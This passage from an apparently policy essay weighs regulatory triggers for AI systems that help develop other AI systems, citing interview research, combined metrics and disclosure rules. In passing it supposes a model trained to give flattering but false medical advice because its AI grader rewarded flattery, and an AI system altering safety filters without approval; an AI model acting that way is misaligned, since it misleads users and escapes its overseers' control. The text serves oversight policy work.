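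The no-explanation trigger covers the compute-saving change and perhaps a hidden bias in the grading, but not anything Model A devised and then taught to an engineer. A company could also name the same expert as the responsible person for dozens of contributions, so the regulator might limit how many one person can be responsible for.

### Can a precise threshold track the real danger?

Many AI researchers doubt that a regulator can write and apply a definition. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were split over whether governments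 should set red lines for it.

One objection was that a precise definition can miss the real concern. Officials can check a benchmark score more easily than "autonomous self-improvement", which is closer to that concern, but a model may reach the score without bringing the feared runaway improvement any closer. A forecasting researcher at a non-profit told the interviewers that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that danger. The 10% trigger, for example, would flag an 18% gain that staff had studied for months but miss a 9% gain that nobody had looked at.

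Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a threshold could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. A researcher at a leading company expected that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to take part may have had unusually strong views. The team found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and one researcher developed the categories for analysing the answers. Seven participants worked for companies that a red line would bind. The interviews took place before most of the measured acceleration of 2026. They are better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many researchers hold each view. For example, the summary reports that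 almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but in the detailed results only five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds.

The participants were also discussing red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, so the participants' doubts are a weaker argument against a duty to report.

There are good arguments for precise lines, even crude ones. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Lifland and colleagues note that corruption is easier to catch under a clear rule than when everything depends on an assessor's judgement. Fist and colleagues add a political reason. People disagree about pacing partly because they disagree about how much acceleration is possible, so someone who expects little acceleration may accept a limit they think no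 company will reach.

The best answer to the objection about precision is to combine several measures. Suppose three tests each miss 30% of the contributions that matter and wrongly flag 20% of those that don't, and that their errors are independent. If a rule applies only when at least two tests agree, the share of important contributions it misses is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

and it wrongly flags about 10% of the others. It therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds than any single test. A rule that applies when any one test is met would miss under 3% of important contributions, but it would flag almost half of the unimportant ones.

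Chan and colleagues take this approach with their 14 metrics, each of which has weaknesses. A rising share of spending on compute may reflect more automation or just higher chip prices. The number of researchers may grow as automation advances, because people become more valuable while some tasks still need them. If spending on compute rises while researchers spend more of their time checking AI output, automation is the more likely explanation.

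Real errors would not be fully independent, because most of the data would come from the same company. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations check the figures. They also note that if people still do one essential task, such as setting the direction of research, automating it could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics. Adding more metrics would not solve this problem, so a regulator would have to watch such tasks separately.

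### Matching the trigger to the purpose

For disclosure, the any-use trigger is probably the best of the four, provided that it applies only to large developers and requires a separate entry for each type of work. The U.S. House bill on self-improving AI comes close but lacks the separate entries. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish the detailed figures voluntarily, and would limit legal mandates for public disclosure to risk management. Voluntary publication would be quicker to start, but companies could leave out the figures that made them look worst. Confidential reports to the regulator would be a reasonable compromise.

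The level-4 trigger is too subjective for a ban, but it could help auditors choose what to examine. In the Model B example, auditors using it would look at the post-training examples and the grading, which could shape the model's behaviour even if no one had read most of the output.

A restriction needs a narrower test, and a regulator could limit it to changes that bring a 10% gain and that no one on the company's staff can explain. Only the compute-saving change clearly meets both conditions. The restriction could apply when the company wants to use such a change in a full training run. By then the company would have results from smaller tests, so officials would not have to predict what Model A might find. The company could go ahead once someone on the staff could explain the change well enough to predict when it might fail, or it could train Model B without the change. Changes that no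 one has read and that bring no gain would need a separate rule, such as a ban on letting an AI system alter safety filters without approval.

None of the four triggers would assign responsibility for harm. If Model B injured someone by giving flattering but false medical advice, the 18% gain in training would be irrelevant. A court would need to know whether Model A's grading had rewarded flattery, who wrote the scoring guide, and whether anyone had checked the scores. A disclosure rule could help by requiring the company to keep records of these things before any harm occurred.
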